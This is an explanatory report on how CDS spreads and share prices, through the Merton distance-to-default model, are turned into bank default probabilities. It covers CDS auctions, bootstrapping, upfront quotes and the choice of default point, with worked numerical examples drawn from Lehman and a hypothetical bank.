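# Market-implied default signals and their record before bank failures

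## Bank insolvency and why it can stay hidden

Market-implied default signals are estimates of a borrower's chance of default, calculated from market prices. For a bank, the two prices that matter most are its share price and the premium on its credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that compensate the buyer if the bank defaults. Both prices move every trading day. A bank's accounts appear once a quarter, and they can make the bank look sound for months or years after its assets have become worth less than its debts, a state called hidden insolvency. Supervisors and investors watch market prices in the hope of spotting it early. Whether they can depends on which events determine what each instrument pays, and on how closely those events follow the bank's real condition.

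### A simple balance sheet

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 10 in cash and 90 in loans and bonds. It owes 95, nearly all of it to depositors who can withdraw any day. The remaining 5 is equity, the shareholders' stake. That is low but realistic. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, put equity at 10% of assets for the average US bank in early 2022.

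If the loans and bonds then lose 6 in value, assets fall to 94 while debts stay at 95, so equity is minus 1. The bank is now insolvent. If it sold everything today at these values, its creditors would get about 99 cents on the dollar and its shareholders would get nothing.

The bank can still pay every bill that falls due. It has 10 in cash, borrowers keep paying interest, and in an ordinary week new deposits roughly replace withdrawals. If the accounts still carry the loans at their old value, they show equity of 5. The bank may recover if asset values do. Its position may also worsen, because shareholders with nothing left to lose have a reason to take large risks. They keep any gains, while creditors bear the losses.

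### Insolvency, illiquidity and runs

A bank is illiquid when it lacks the cash to pay what people demand today, whatever its assets are worth in the long run. The bank above, with its assets back at 100, would become illiquid if depositors asked for 11 in one morning and nobody would lend against its loans.

A run is a rush of withdrawals, and it can turn illiquidity into insolvency. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence on why banks fail, show how with a small model. Depositors see what the loans will eventually pay and decide whether to withdraw now. If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, the bank goes into receivership, where an official collects the assets for the creditors, and the loans fetch less than they would have in the bank's own hands. Write D for deposits, C for cash, L for the face value of the loans and ρ for the fraction of loan value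 that receivership destroys. Two thresholds for the loans' eventual payoff, per unit of face value, then decide the bank's fate:

- solvency threshold = (D − C) / L
- liquidity threshold = (D − C) / ((1 − ρ) × L)

With the numbers above, the solvency threshold is 85/90, or 0.94. If receivership destroys a tenth of loan value, the liquidity threshold is 85/81, or 1.05. Below 0.94, the bank fails even if every depositor keeps their money in. Above 1.05, it survives any run. Between the two, it survives unless depositors run.

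The healthy version of the bank, whose loans will pay exactly 1, is in that middle zone. A run would use up its cash of 10 and leave it owing 85, with loans it could sell for only 81. So a depositor who expects the others to run is better off running too. After the loss of 6, the loans pay 0.93, and the bank is insolvent with or without a run.

Such a bank can stay open because some depositors are inattentive. Economists call them "sleepy" because they leave their money in the bank whatever its condition. If attentive depositors hold no more than 10 of the 95 in deposits, the bank has enough cash to repay everyone who might leave, and its insolvency becomes visible only when loan repayments fall short.

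Correia and colleagues report in their review that US national banks that failed from 1865 to 1934, mostly before federal deposit insurance, had assets covering on average 75% of what they owed. Creditors lost money in 81% of the failures. The share of failures that involved a run on a solvent bank was 8% if receivership destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value. Nobody can observe the true loss from receivership, so the evidence can't narrow this range. But even at 22%, most of the failed banks were insolvent before any run, so there was usually an insolvency to detect.

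A bank's solvency can also depend on what its depositors believe, even when it could sell all its assets at the full market price. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a bank that holds 10 in cash and 90 in government bonds that pay 3% forever, and owes 90 to depositors who also receive 3%. Market interest rates then rise to 4%. The bonds are now worth 67.5, so the bank has total assets of 77.5 against deposits of 90 and appears deeply insolvent. But if depositors keep accepting 3%, which is below the market rate, the present value of what the bank must pay them also falls to 67.5, and the bank is still worth 10.

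The gain lasts only while depositors stay, since anyone who leaves takes out the full face value. Suppose deposits above the insurance limit make up 80 of the 90. If depositors withdraw half of that 80, the bank is left with assets of 37.5 and deposits that cost it 37.5, so one more withdrawal makes it insolvent. Economists call the value of cheap, stable deposits the deposit franchise, and careful analysts can disagree about whether a bank is insolvent because they value that franchise differently.

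### Why accounts and supervisory ratings trail

Accounting rules are one reason losses stay hidden. A loan that a bank intends to keep stays on its books at roughly the amount lent, less a provision for expected losses. Bonds that the bank labels "held to maturity" stay near their cost. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, reports the gap between market value and book value as unrealized losses. Its *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025* put these losses at $207.4 billion on held-to-maturity bonds alone at the end of 2025. The total for all securities reached $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026), while the FDIC's list of problem banks included 39 of 4,205 institutions.

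These figures leave out loans. To include them, Jiang and colleagues used each bank's filings to find when its loans and bonds mature, then applied the price declines of traded Treasury and mortgage bonds with similar maturities. Between early 2022 and early 2023, while the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, the average bank's assets lost about 10% of their value. Across all US banks, assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their book value, a gap equal to 96% of the capital the banks had held beforehand. Other researchers, using shorter maturities and different prices, estimated the gap at about $1.1 trillion, or close to half of that capital.

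Losses from borrowers who will not repay are harder to see, because the bank itself judges how much to set aside for them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023 to study what happens when outsiders check that judgment. Examiners typically visit every 12 or 18 months, and more often once a bank is in trouble. Banks are much more likely to correct their earlier accounts right after a visit. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% revised their equity downward in the quarter after an examination and 2% revised it upward. Such corrections explain up to half of the fall in capital that failing banks report over their last five years.

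A weak bank's accounts therefore depend partly on its supervisors, and they can be wrong until someone examines the bank. Even accurate accounts arrive late. US bank holding companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file, so a loss in early January may not become public until the second week of May.

Supervisors also grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and keep the grade secret. These grades can identify close to 90% of the banks that fail within a year while wrongly flagging around 5% of the others. Some of this accuracy is circular, since the supervisors who grade a bank also decide when to close it. Over longer horizons, the grades predict failure less well than simple ratios from public accounts. In the five years before failure, 46% of failing banks' grades were a 2 ("satisfactory"). Silicon Valley Bank also had a 2 when it failed in March 2023. Gopalan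 and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found that examiners began to downgrade the riskier banks only after interest rates had started to rise, and did not downgrade banks for relying heavily on uninsured deposits.

A bank's accounts usually show that it is weak, but not how large its shortfall is or when it will fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used US data from 1863 to 2024 and found that failures were highly predictable from a few public accounting figures that showed mounting losses, shrinking capital and growing dependence on expensive funding.

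### Three endings that people call failure

In a bankruptcy, the bank stops paying and a court or administrator shares out what its assets bring in. Shareholders get nothing until every creditor has been paid in full. Subordinated bondholders, who agreed in advance to rank behind other creditors, lose money before ordinary bondholders do. In the example above, the loss of 6 takes all 5 of the shareholders' money and 1 from the creditors. Lehman Brothers ended this way in 2008, with far larger losses.

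In a rescue or forced sale, a government puts in money or a stronger bank buys the weak one and takes over its debts. Creditors usually get everything they are owed, and shareholders keep a small fraction of what they had. Bear Stearns in 2008 and Credit Suisse in 2023 are examples, although in Credit Suisse's case the Swiss authorities broke the usual order of losses by wiping out one class of bonds while shareholders still received something.

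Most US banks that fail are now seized, meaning the authorities take them from their owners. Officials close the bank, almost always on a Friday, and sell it to another bank that takes on all the deposits, according to Correia and colleagues' study of supervision. Shareholders lose everything, bondholders can lose heavily, and insured depositors lose nothing. Uninsured depositors can legally lose money, but the US government covered those at Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC's insurance fund absorbs the remaining losses, which average 23 cents per dollar of assets on the failed bank's books.

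Correia and colleagues found that low equity in a bank's published accounts usually triggers its seizure. A bank whose accounts hide its losses can therefore avoid seizure even when it is insolvent.

### What a price might add

Traders quote the yearly premium on a CDS, called its spread, in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point of the debt insured. At a spread of 100 basis points, insuring $100 of a bank's debt costs $1 a year. The seller of a CDS can lose whatever part of the debt creditors fail to recover after a default, while a shareholder can lose the whole stake in any of the three endings. A rescue that ruins the shareholders may cost the CDS seller nothing. So if investors expect a government to save a bank, a falling share price and a steady CDS spread can both be correct.

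Traders have some advantages over accounts in detecting insolvency, because they can revalue a bank's bonds every day and they profit from being right before others. The calculation by Jiang and colleagues used only public filings and market prices. In *Were Information Intermediaries Sensitive to the Financial Statement-based Leading Indicators*, Desai, Rajgopal and Yu tested whether short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them to profit from a fall, spotted trouble at US banks before the 2008 crisis. Short selling beyond its normal level rose from 0.66% in March 2005 to 2.4% in March 2007 and 4.48% a year later. It rose most at banks whose accounts already contained warning signs. Stock analysts' recommendations and Standard & Poor's credit ratings hardly moved, though only 59 of the banks had such a rating. The study cannot establish whether the short sellers had private information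 or just read the filings more carefully than others. It also could not test CDS spreads properly, because only eight of its banks had CDS contracts.

Other banks can know even more, because they lend to the bank and see how badly it needs cash. During the German banking crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but other banks withdrew their money almost exclusively from those that later failed, according to research cited in a review by Correia and colleagues. Examiners and market participants each have some information the other lacks. Examiners read loan files that traders don't see, and earlier work found that changes in the confidential grades they give banks reach share prices only with a delay.

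Using a price as an alarm requires a threshold, such as a CDS spread of 300 basis points. The lead time is the time between the price crossing the threshold and the bank failing. An early warning leaves time to raise capital, arrange a sale or move money out, but if the price crosses the threshold only after a run has begun, it adds no information beyond the news. A false alarm is a crossing that isn't followed by a failure within the period the signal is meant to cover. Lowering the threshold lengthens the lead time and catches more failures, but also causes more false alarms.

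Because bank failures are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small share of healthy banks. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, and an alarm catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other banks. It flags 9 banks that fail and about 50 that do not, so roughly 85% of its warnings are false.

An insolvent bank doesn't always fail, so a signal that wrongly predicts failure may still be correct about insolvency. Jiang and colleagues counted 2,315 US banks, with $11 trillion in combined assets, whose assets were worth less than their debts at March 2023 market prices. Only a few had failed a year later. In the meantime, the government had protected the uninsured depositors of the failed banks, and the Federal Reserve had lent other banks more than the market value of the bonds they pledged. A signal that predicted failure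 for all 2,315 banks would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Whether those banks were insolvent depends on the value of their deposit franchises, which can't be determined from the number of failures.

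## From a credit default swap spread to a default probability

A CDS pays out if the bank defaults, whatever its assets are worth, and its spread depends on both the probability of default and the size of the loss. Calculating the probability from the spread therefore requires specifying exactly what the contract pays and assuming a size for the loss.

### Who pays what

The buyer of a CDS pays the premium every quarter, most commonly for five years, and stops paying if the borrower named in the contract, called the reference entity, defaults. The seller then pays the buyer the difference between the debt's face value and its value after default. Bomfim (2022), in *Credit Default Swaps*, gives the example of $100 million of debt insured at 40 basis points a year. The buyer pays $100,000 a quarter. If the borrower defaults and its debt is then worth 20 cents on the dollar, the seller owes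 $80 million and the contract ends.

The buyer does not need to own any of the debt. Someone who expects a bank to weaken can buy protection, wait for the spread to rise and close out the contract at a profit, even if the bank never defaults.

### What triggers a payment

Each contract lists the credit events that trigger a payout, mainly bankruptcy and failure to pay. Some contracts also cover restructuring, in which a troubled borrower gets its creditors to accept less money or later payment. Standard North American contracts dropped restructuring in April 2009, and *Europe prepares for changes to credit default swap contracts* describes bankruptcy and failure to pay as their only triggers. In *The CDS Big Bang* (2009), a guide to that year's reforms, the data company Markit expected European contracts to keep restructuring, because bankruptcy law in many European countries makes it hard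 for a company to file. A contract that covers more events costs more, so two contracts on the same bank can have different spreads even when everyone agrees about its health.

Since 2009, committees of dealers and investors under the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, have decided whether a credit event has happened. One ruled on Credit Suisse in 2023. In practice, a hidden insolvency triggers no payout as long as the bank keeps paying its debts.

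### How an auction sets the payout

Swap buyers originally handed over defaulted bonds and received their face value. This became awkward once traders had insured more debt than existed, because buyers rushed to find bonds to deliver and drove up their price. In 2005 dealers began holding auctions that set one price for the defaulted debt. *Are CDS Auctions Biased and Inefficient?* counts 121 defaults settled this way by May 2016.

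Markit and Creditex ran the auctions, and their *Credit Event Auction Primer* (2010) works through a hypothetical example with ten dealers. Prices are per 100 of face value.

1. Each dealer quotes a price at which it would buy the defaulted bonds and another, two points higher, at which it would sell them. The organisers remove quotes where one dealer's buying price is above another's selling price. They then average the best half of the remaining quotes, which gives a midpoint of 55.75.
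2. Dealers submit requests, including their clients', to buy or sell bonds at whatever the final price turns out to be. Here they want to sell $48 million and buy $36 million, which leaves $12 million to sell.
3. Two or three hours later, dealers and investors bid for that $12 million. The organisers accept bids from the highest down, and the bid that uses up the last of the bonds sets the final price. In this case it is 55.75 again, so sellers of protection pay 44.25 per 100 insured.

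A cap prevents anyone from moving the price with a very high bid. One bidder offers 57, but the organisers treat the bid as 56.75, one point above the midpoint. Buyers of protection who own the bonds can also ask to sell them in the auction. They then receive full face value in total whatever the auction price, because a lower bond price is offset by a larger CDS payout.

The first stage of Lehman's auction in October 2008 gave a price of 9.75 (Salmon 2008, *Lehman CDS*), with $4.92 billion of bonds to sell (Euromoney, *Protection sellers face high payouts in Lehman CDS auction*). The final price was 8.625, so sellers of protection owed 91.375 per 100. *Lehman recovery rate set at 8.625%* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the final price was about four points below the market price of Lehman's defaulted debt. Supply and demand within an auction can even push the price of subordinated debt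 above that of the senior debt that ranks ahead of it. This happened shortly before Lehman's auction, when buyers outnumbered sellers in the auctions for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The relevant recovery rate for a CDS is this auction price. The amount creditors eventually collect from the bankruptcy, perhaps years later, does not affect the payout.

### Deriving the formula

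Write s for the spread, R for the recovery rate and λ for the hazard rate, the chance per year that the bank defaults, given that it has not done so yet. Take a short period of length Δt and a bank that is still paying its debts. For each dollar insured:

- the buyer pays s × Δt
- the bank defaults with probability λ × Δt, and the seller then pays 1 − R
- the seller's expected payout is therefore λ × Δt × (1 − R)

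If no money changes hands at the start, the contract is fair only if the expected premiums equal the expected payout. Suppose the hazard rate stays the same throughout. Then the two sides balance in every short period, and interest rates drop out, because discounting shrinks the premium and the payout for a given date by the same factor. Setting them equal gives s = λ × (1 − R), or:

- hazard rate = spread / (1 − recovery rate)

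To survive T years the bank must survive every short period in them, each with probability 1 − λ × Δt. As the periods get shorter, the product of these probabilities approaches exp(−λ × T), so:

- probability of default within T years = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × T)

The default probability implied by a swap spread is risk-neutral. It reflects the extra pay that sellers demand for bearing risk, so it is usually higher than the real probability of default.

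### Lehman at 376 basis points

CFO magazine reported that Lehman Brothers' CDS traded at 376 basis points on 20 August 2008, less than four weeks before the bank went bankrupt. The magazine did not give the maturity, so the calculation here uses the usual five years.

Traders conventionally assume that creditors recover 40%. The hazard rate is then 0.0376 / 0.6, or about 6.3% a year. Over five years the probability of default is 1 − exp(−0.313), or about 27%. With the 8.625% recovery rate from the later auction, the hazard rate is 0.0376 / 0.91375, or 4.1% a year, and the five-year probability is 19%.

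Assuming that creditors lose more in a default implies a lower default probability, because the spread is fixed at what traders paid that day. If each default costs the seller more, the same premium covers fewer defaults.

| Assumed recovery | Hazard rate per year | Default within 1 year | Default within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.625% | 4.1% | 4% | 19% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 5% | 21% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 6% | 27% |
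| 60% | 9.4% | 9% | 37% |
| 83% | 22.1% | 20% | 67% |

The range in the table is realistic. The textbook chapter *Reduced-Form Models* gives average recoveries of 15% to 25% for junior unsecured bonds and 35% to 45% for bonds ranking above them, roughly in line with the 40% convention. Recoveries in individual auctions have been far from 40%. For one week of June 2009, Mondo Visione's *Markit and Creditex complete General Motors credit event auction* listed 12.5% for General Motors, 10.25% for the Kazakh bank BTA and 4.875% for the directory publisher R.H. Donnelley. DerivSource reported 83% for the paper company Tembec.

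The formula should use the recovery that traders expected in August, weighted over all the ways Lehman might have defaulted. Nobody knew the auction price then, so the 19% is not a corrected version of the 27%. The expected recovery can't be worked out from the spread alone, because the spread fixes only the product of the hazard rate and the loss. For example, a hazard rate of 6.3% with a 60% loss gives the same spread as a hazard rate of 4.1% with a 91% loss.

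The expected recovery also affects how to read a change in a spread. Lehman's spread had doubled since early May. If traders expected a 40% recovery on both dates, the hazard rate doubled too. But if they had lowered their expected recovery from 40% to 8.625%, the hazard rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.1%, and most of the increase in the spread came from the larger expected loss. *What does the CDS market imply for a U.S. default?* (Benzoni, Cabanilla and colleagues, 2023) found that a high expected loss contributed to the rise in CDS spreads on US government debt during the 2023 dispute over the federal debt limit.

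An alarm set at a fixed spread therefore triggers at a fixed level of expected annual losses. A threshold of 300 basis points corresponds to a hazard rate of 5% at 40% recovery and 3.3% at 10% recovery.

### One-year and five-year protection

Dealers quote spreads for several maturities, commonly one, three, five, seven and ten years, which together make up the term structure. If the hazard rate were constant, the formula would give the same spread for every maturity. Longer protection usually has a higher spread, because a borrower that is sound today has more time to get into trouble.

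When one-year protection costs more than five-year protection, the term structure is inverted. Traders then think the borrower is most likely to default soon, and will be safer if it survives the next year. The term structure for Italy's government debt was inverted in November 2011, during the European debt crisis, with the one-year spread well above the five-year and ten-year spreads. Italy did not default, and Bomfim shows that the slope was upward again by the end of 2021.

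Analysts estimate the timing of default by working out hazard rates one maturity at a time, a procedure called bootstrapping. *Charting a Course Through the CDS Big Bang* (Beumee, Brigo and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual method, and *Multi-Credit Calibration via Elastically Stopped Lévy Processes* (2026) still relies on it. Analysts assume that the hazard rate is constant between one quoted maturity and the next. The one-year spread gives the hazard rate for the first year. They keep that rate fixed and find the rate for years two and three that makes the three-year contract fair, then do the same for years four and five using the five-year contract.

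This example uses an invented bank with an inverted term structure and 40% recovery. Zero interest rates and continuous premium payments keep the arithmetic short.

| Maturity | Spread | Hazard rate since the previous maturity | Default by this maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900 bp | 15.0% | 14% |
| 3 years | 600 bp | 7.1% | 25% |
| 5 years | 500 bp | 5.4% | 33% |

The first row uses the simple formula, 0.09 / 0.6. In the second row, a buyer of three-year protection pays 600 basis points during the first year for a risk worth 900. For the contract to be fair, the risk in the following two years has to be worth less than 600. The hazard rate in those years that makes it fair is 7.1%, worth 426 basis points a year.

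The five-year spread alone gives a five-year default probability of 34%, which is nearly right, but it gives a first-year probability of 8%, while the full set of quotes implies 14%. The first year matters most for an early warning, so the five-year spread is a poor guide when default is near.

Bootstrapping can produce a negative hazard rate, which is impossible because a default can't be undone. In the example, this would happen for years four and five if the five-year quote were 350 basis points. *From bid-ask credit default swap quotes to risk-neutral default probabilities* (2021) warns that the standard method can produce such results in some market conditions. A negative rate may mean that a quote is stale, or that the assumed recovery or the constant rate between maturities is wrong.

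### Points paid upfront

If a bank defaults within weeks, a seller paid by a yearly premium collects little. A seller who charges 1,600 basis points a year has collected 4% of the insured debt if the bank defaults after three months, and owes 60% if recovery is 40%. So sellers ask for much of the price upfront when a borrower is distressed. Dealers quote this upfront payment in points, each equal to 1% of the insured debt.

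Before 2009, upfront payments were largely confined to distressed names. Since then, standard contracts in North America have carried a fixed premium of either 100 or 500 basis points, which makes them easier to trade and cancel against each other. As BIS's *The "Big Bang" in the CDS market* (2010) explains, an upfront payment makes up the difference between the fixed premium and the fair one. It equals:

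- (fair spread − fixed premium) × the expected number of years of premiums, discounted for interest

The buyer pays an upfront amount if the fair spread is above the fixed premium, and receives one if the fair spread is below it. Markit shows several equivalent ways to pay for a contract with a fair spread of 625 basis points, for about $10 million of debt. The buyer can pay 625 basis points a year and nothing upfront, 500 a year and $485,000 upfront, 100 a year and $2 million upfront, or $2.4 million upfront and nothing afterwards.

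Misreading the form of a quote can badly distort the default probability. Suppose a bank trades at 30 points upfront plus 500 basis points a year for five years. With 40% recovery, a constant hazard rate and no interest, the fair spread is about 1,580 basis points and the five-year probability of default is 73%. Treating the 500 basis points as the whole spread gives 34%, while treating the 30 points as a yearly premium gives 92%. Spreading the 30 points evenly over five years and adding the 500 basis points gives 1,100 basis points a year, which implies 60%. This is still too low because premiums stop at default, and for a bank this weak the buyer can expect to pay them for only about 2.8 years.

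Very high upfront quotes contain more information about recovery than about the chance of default. Markit's March 2009 guide includes a sample quote of 84 to 86 points for General Motors. If creditors were going to recover 40%, the payout would be only 60 points, so even a certain default would not justify paying 84. A buyer at that price must expect a recovery below 16%. The June auction price of 12.5 was consistent with this. The market's standard conversion from points to a yearly spread assumes a recovery of either 40% or 20%. Beumee and colleagues point out that this conversion fails when the upfront payment and the assumed recovery add up to more than 100% of the debt, and they propose adding a 0% option for such cases.

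Even for healthier borrowers, the quoted spread may be a converted number that nobody pays. In another of Markit's samples, a "conventional spread" of 198 basis points represents a premium of 100 basis points a year plus $414,213 upfront on $10 million of debt. The conversion assumes a separate constant hazard rate for each maturity. Beumee and colleagues show why this is inconsistent, using a bank with three-year and five-year quotes. The two quotes imply different constant hazard rates, and so different default risks over the same next two years. An ordinary bootstrap from converted spreads therefore gives the wrong hazard rates, and the safe procedure is to start from the upfront payments.

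### Where the simple formula stops being accurate

The timing of payments hardly changes the estimated default probability. In Bomfim's more exact version, premiums arrive every quarter and the seller pays at the end of the quarter in which the default happens. With Lehman's spread of 376 basis points and 40% recovery, this version gives a five-year default probability of 26.7%, compared with 26.9% from the simple formula.

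A common shortcut, which multiplies the hazard rate by the number of years and leaves out the exponential, causes larger errors. O'Reilly's *CDS Spreads and Default Probabilities* justifies dividing the spread by one minus recovery for short contracts, where the difference is small. Over five years, the shortcut gives a default probability of 31% for Lehman and 132% for the bank with a fair spread of 1,580 basis points.

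Both versions can also be wrong because they assume that the recovery rate is known in advance and is the same whenever default occurs. This is doubtful for a bank, since creditors are likely to recover less from a default during a general crisis than from one in calm markets. The usual calculation further assumes that interest rates and default are independent, although a rise in rates can itself make a bank insolvent, as in 2023.

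The calculation also assumes that the seller can pay. Many sellers are themselves banks or securities firms, and the buyer loses most if the seller and the reference entity default together. A buyer who fears this pays less for protection, so the spread understates the reference entity's default risk. Sellers now post collateral, and by late 2020 about 62% of the contracts held by major dealers were with central counterparties, which are clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller.

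The calculation also requires a spread at which people actually trade. *Modelling Credit Default Swaps* (2014) argues that the standard model has serious inadequacies for rarely traded contracts, where a quoted spread may be little more than a dealer's guess.

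## From a share price to a distance to default

Few banks have frequently traded CDS, but every listed bank has a share price that moves through the day. Shares are harder to interpret than CDS because no credit event triggers their payoff. To get from a share price to a probability of default, analysts need a model that links the shares to the value of the bank's assets and to how much that value fluctuates.

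### Shares as a call option on the assets

The economist Robert Merton developed the standard model. According to *Harvards Financial Scientist* (2025), he first applied option pricing to default risk in a 1970 working paper. Later work builds on the published version, *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (Merton, 1974). Its central idea is that a firm's shares are a call option on its assets. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price.

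In Merton's model, a firm has a single debt that falls due on a single date. If the firm owes 95 in a year's time and its assets are then worth 110, the shareholders pay the 95 and keep 15. If the assets are worth only 90, the creditors take the 90 and the shareholders get nothing. The shareholders therefore receive the same amounts as the holder of a call option on the assets with a strike price of 95.

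An option can be valuable even when using it today would lose money, because things may improve before it expires. The insolvent bank in this report's first example has assets of 94 and debts of 95. If the debts fall due in a year, interest rates are zero and the assets have a yearly volatility of 3%, the option formula values the bank's shares at 0.70, compared with about 5 when the assets were worth 100. A positive share price therefore does not show that a bank is solvent.

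Traders adopted the formula for pricing ordinary options within two years of its publication in 1973, but according to *Model Mind* (2025), Merton's model of debt took much longer to be widely used in practice. The model requires the market value of a firm's assets and the volatility of that value, and nobody can observe either. In the late 1980s a company called KMV began to work both out from share prices. Moody's, the credit rating company, bought KMV in 2002 for $210 million.

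### Two equations and two unknowns

Write E for the market value of all the shares, V for the value of the assets, F for the debts, T for the number of years until they fall due and r for the interest rate on safe debt. The volatility of the shares is σE and that of the assets is σV. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal curve falls below x. The model then gives two equations:

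- E = V × N(d1) − F × exp(−r × T) × N(d2)
- σE = (V / E) × N(d1) × σV

where

- d1 = [ln(V / F) + (r + σV² / 2) × T] / (σV × √T)
- d2 = d1 − σV × √T

The first equation is the Black-Scholes formula for a call option. In the second, V / E measures leverage. If assets are 100 and equity is 5, a 1% change in assets is 1, or 20% of the equity. N(d1) is how much the equity gains when the assets gain 1. It is close to 1 for a safe firm, whose shareholders receive nearly all of any gain, and falls towards 0 for a firm near default, where creditors receive more of it.

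Analysts know E, F and r, choose T, and can estimate σE from past share prices. That leaves two equations for the two unknowns, V and σV. Analysts could solve them simultaneously, but Bharath and Shumway (2006) report in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model* that KMV considered the results poor. One problem is that the second equation holds only at a given instant. If a bank's shares have halved over the past year, its leverage has risen, and a volatility measured over the whole year mixes periods with different leverage.

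The usual alternative uses only the first equation and repeats a loop:

1. Guess the asset volatility.
2. Use the guess to solve the first equation for the asset value on each day of the past year.
3. Calculate the volatility of this series of asset values, along with its average growth.
4. Put the new volatility back into step 2, and repeat until it stops changing.

Nagel and Purnanandam (2019), in *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, solved both equations at once for US banks and found that the loop gave similar results.

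With V and σV in hand, and μ for the expected yearly growth of the assets, the distance to default is:

- distance = [ln(V / F) + (μ − σV² / 2) × T] / (σV × √T)

The numerator is the percentage cushion between assets and debts, plus the growth that analysts expect over the period. The formula subtracts a small amount, σV² / 2, because ups and downs reduce compound growth. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an investor 1% poorer. Dividing by the denominator converts the cushion into standard deviations.

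### A bank with equity of 5

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, debts of 95 and shares with a yearly volatility of 60%, and its assets are expected to grow by 3% over the coming year. Multiplying the share volatility by the ratio of equity to assets gives a quick estimate of the asset volatility, which amounts to setting N(d1) to 1.

- asset volatility = 60% × 5 / 100 = 3%
- distance = (0.0513 + 0.03 − 0.00045) / 0.03 = 2.7
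- probability of default = N(−2.7) = 0.4%

Solving the two equations properly, with a safe interest rate of zero, gives an asset value of 99.9 and an asset volatility of 3.2%. The distance to default is then 2.5 and the probability of default is 0.6%, so the quick method is adequate here.

The assumed growth rate matters much more. The 3% growth contributes one of the 2.7 standard deviations, because the asset volatility is also 3%. For an industrial firm with an asset volatility of 28%, it would contribute only a tenth of a standard deviation. The calculation also keeps the bank's debts at 95 all year, although most banks pay interest. Nagel and Purnanandam add the interest due over the period to the debts. If this bank's debts also grow at 3%, the distance falls to 1.7 and the probability rises to 4.5%, more than ten times the first estimate.

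Share volatility has a similar effect. If it is 90% instead of 60%, asset volatility is 4.5%, the distance to default is 1.8 and the probability of default is 3.7%. But analysts usually estimate volatility from past returns, so the estimate rises late. Suppose a bank's shares have had a volatility of 30% for eleven months and 150% in the latest month. A one-year window that weights each day equally gives 52%. Carlson, King and Lewis reduced this delay in *Distress in the Financial Sector and Economic Activity* (2008) by giving recent days more weight. Analysts can also take volatility from option prices, which reflect what traders expect, but many banks have no actively traded options.

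### From a distance to a probability

Merton's model assumes that percentage changes in asset value follow a normal curve, so the last step of the example read the default probability from that curve. If μ is the growth investors expect, the result estimates the real-world probability. Replacing μ with the safe interest rate gives a risk-neutral probability, the kind a CDS spread implies.

Large losses are more common than the normal curve predicts. At a distance of 4, the curve gives a default probability of about 3 in 100,000. At 5.6, it gives about 1 in 90 million, which is too small for any record of actual defaults to confirm. KMV therefore replaced the curve with a table of past defaults. For a firm at a distance of 2.7, an analyst finds past firms at about the same distance and calculates the share that defaulted within a year. Moody's KMV calls this share an expected default frequency.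 The software guide *KMV / Crosbie-Bohn adjustments* puts the number of past defaults in the table at about 11,700.

The company also changed the underlying model. Moody's KMV (2006) describes a version with five classes of claims on the firm, including preferred and convertible shares, in which default can happen at any time before the horizon. In Merton's model, the firm has one debt and can default only on the day it falls due.

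A table of past defaults corrects the average level of the probabilities but leaves the order of the firms unchanged, because it gives all firms at the same distance the same probability. The model is best at ranking firms. In *Robustness of distance to default*, Lando calls its ranking striking, given how much less well it captures the level of default probabilities. Carlson and colleagues took a similar view when they calculated distances for the 25 largest US financial firms from 1973 to 2007. They acknowledged doubts about the model's default probabilities for such heavily indebted firms, and relied on how the distances changed over time.

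### Choosing the default point

The distance to default depends on the level of assets at which a firm is assumed to default. KMV found that firms tend to default when their assets fall to about their short-term debt plus half their long-term debt. An industrial firm whose assets are worth less than its total debt can often keep operating for years if its bonds don't mature soon.

Nagel and Purnanandam argue that this is less plausible for banks. Most of a bank's debts are short-term, and lenders would probably refuse to renew them if the long-term debts made the bank insolvent. Capital rules also take all of a bank's debts into account. Nagel and Purnanandam therefore set the default point at total debts, and Carlson and colleagues did the same.

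Regulators may intervene even earlier. Sy and Chan-Lau (2006), in *Distance-to-Default in Banking*, proposed a distance to capital, which measures how far a bank is from breaching its minimum capital requirement. If the rules require equity of at least a fraction c of assets, the bank is in breach once V − F is less than c × V. Rearranging gives a new default point:

- default point = F / (1 − c)

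The rest of the calculation stays the same. The table applies each choice to the bank above, assuming 80 of its debt is short-term and 15 is long-term.

| Default point | Level | Distance | Probability within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term debts plus half of long-term debts | 87.5 | 5.4 | about 1 in 37 million |
| All debts | 95.0 | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| All debts, with 3% interest | 97.9 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
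| Minimum equity of 4% of assets | 99.0 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Minimum equity of 8% of assets | 103.3 | −0.1 | 53% |

These choices can move a bank's estimated probability of default across nearly the whole range from zero to 50%, because the asset values that trigger each event are only a few percentage points apart. A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 30 would look safe under any of them.

The last row uses the 8% minimum from *Forecasting bank default with the Merton model*, by Jo, Choi and colleagues, which takes it from the first Basel accord, an international agreement on bank capital. The paper applies the minimum to total assets, but the accord applies it to risk-weighted assets, which count safe holdings such as government bonds at less than their full value. A bank with equity of 5 meets the 8% rule if its risk-weighted assets are no more than 62.5, so a distance to capital below zero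 does not prove that a real bank has broken the rules.

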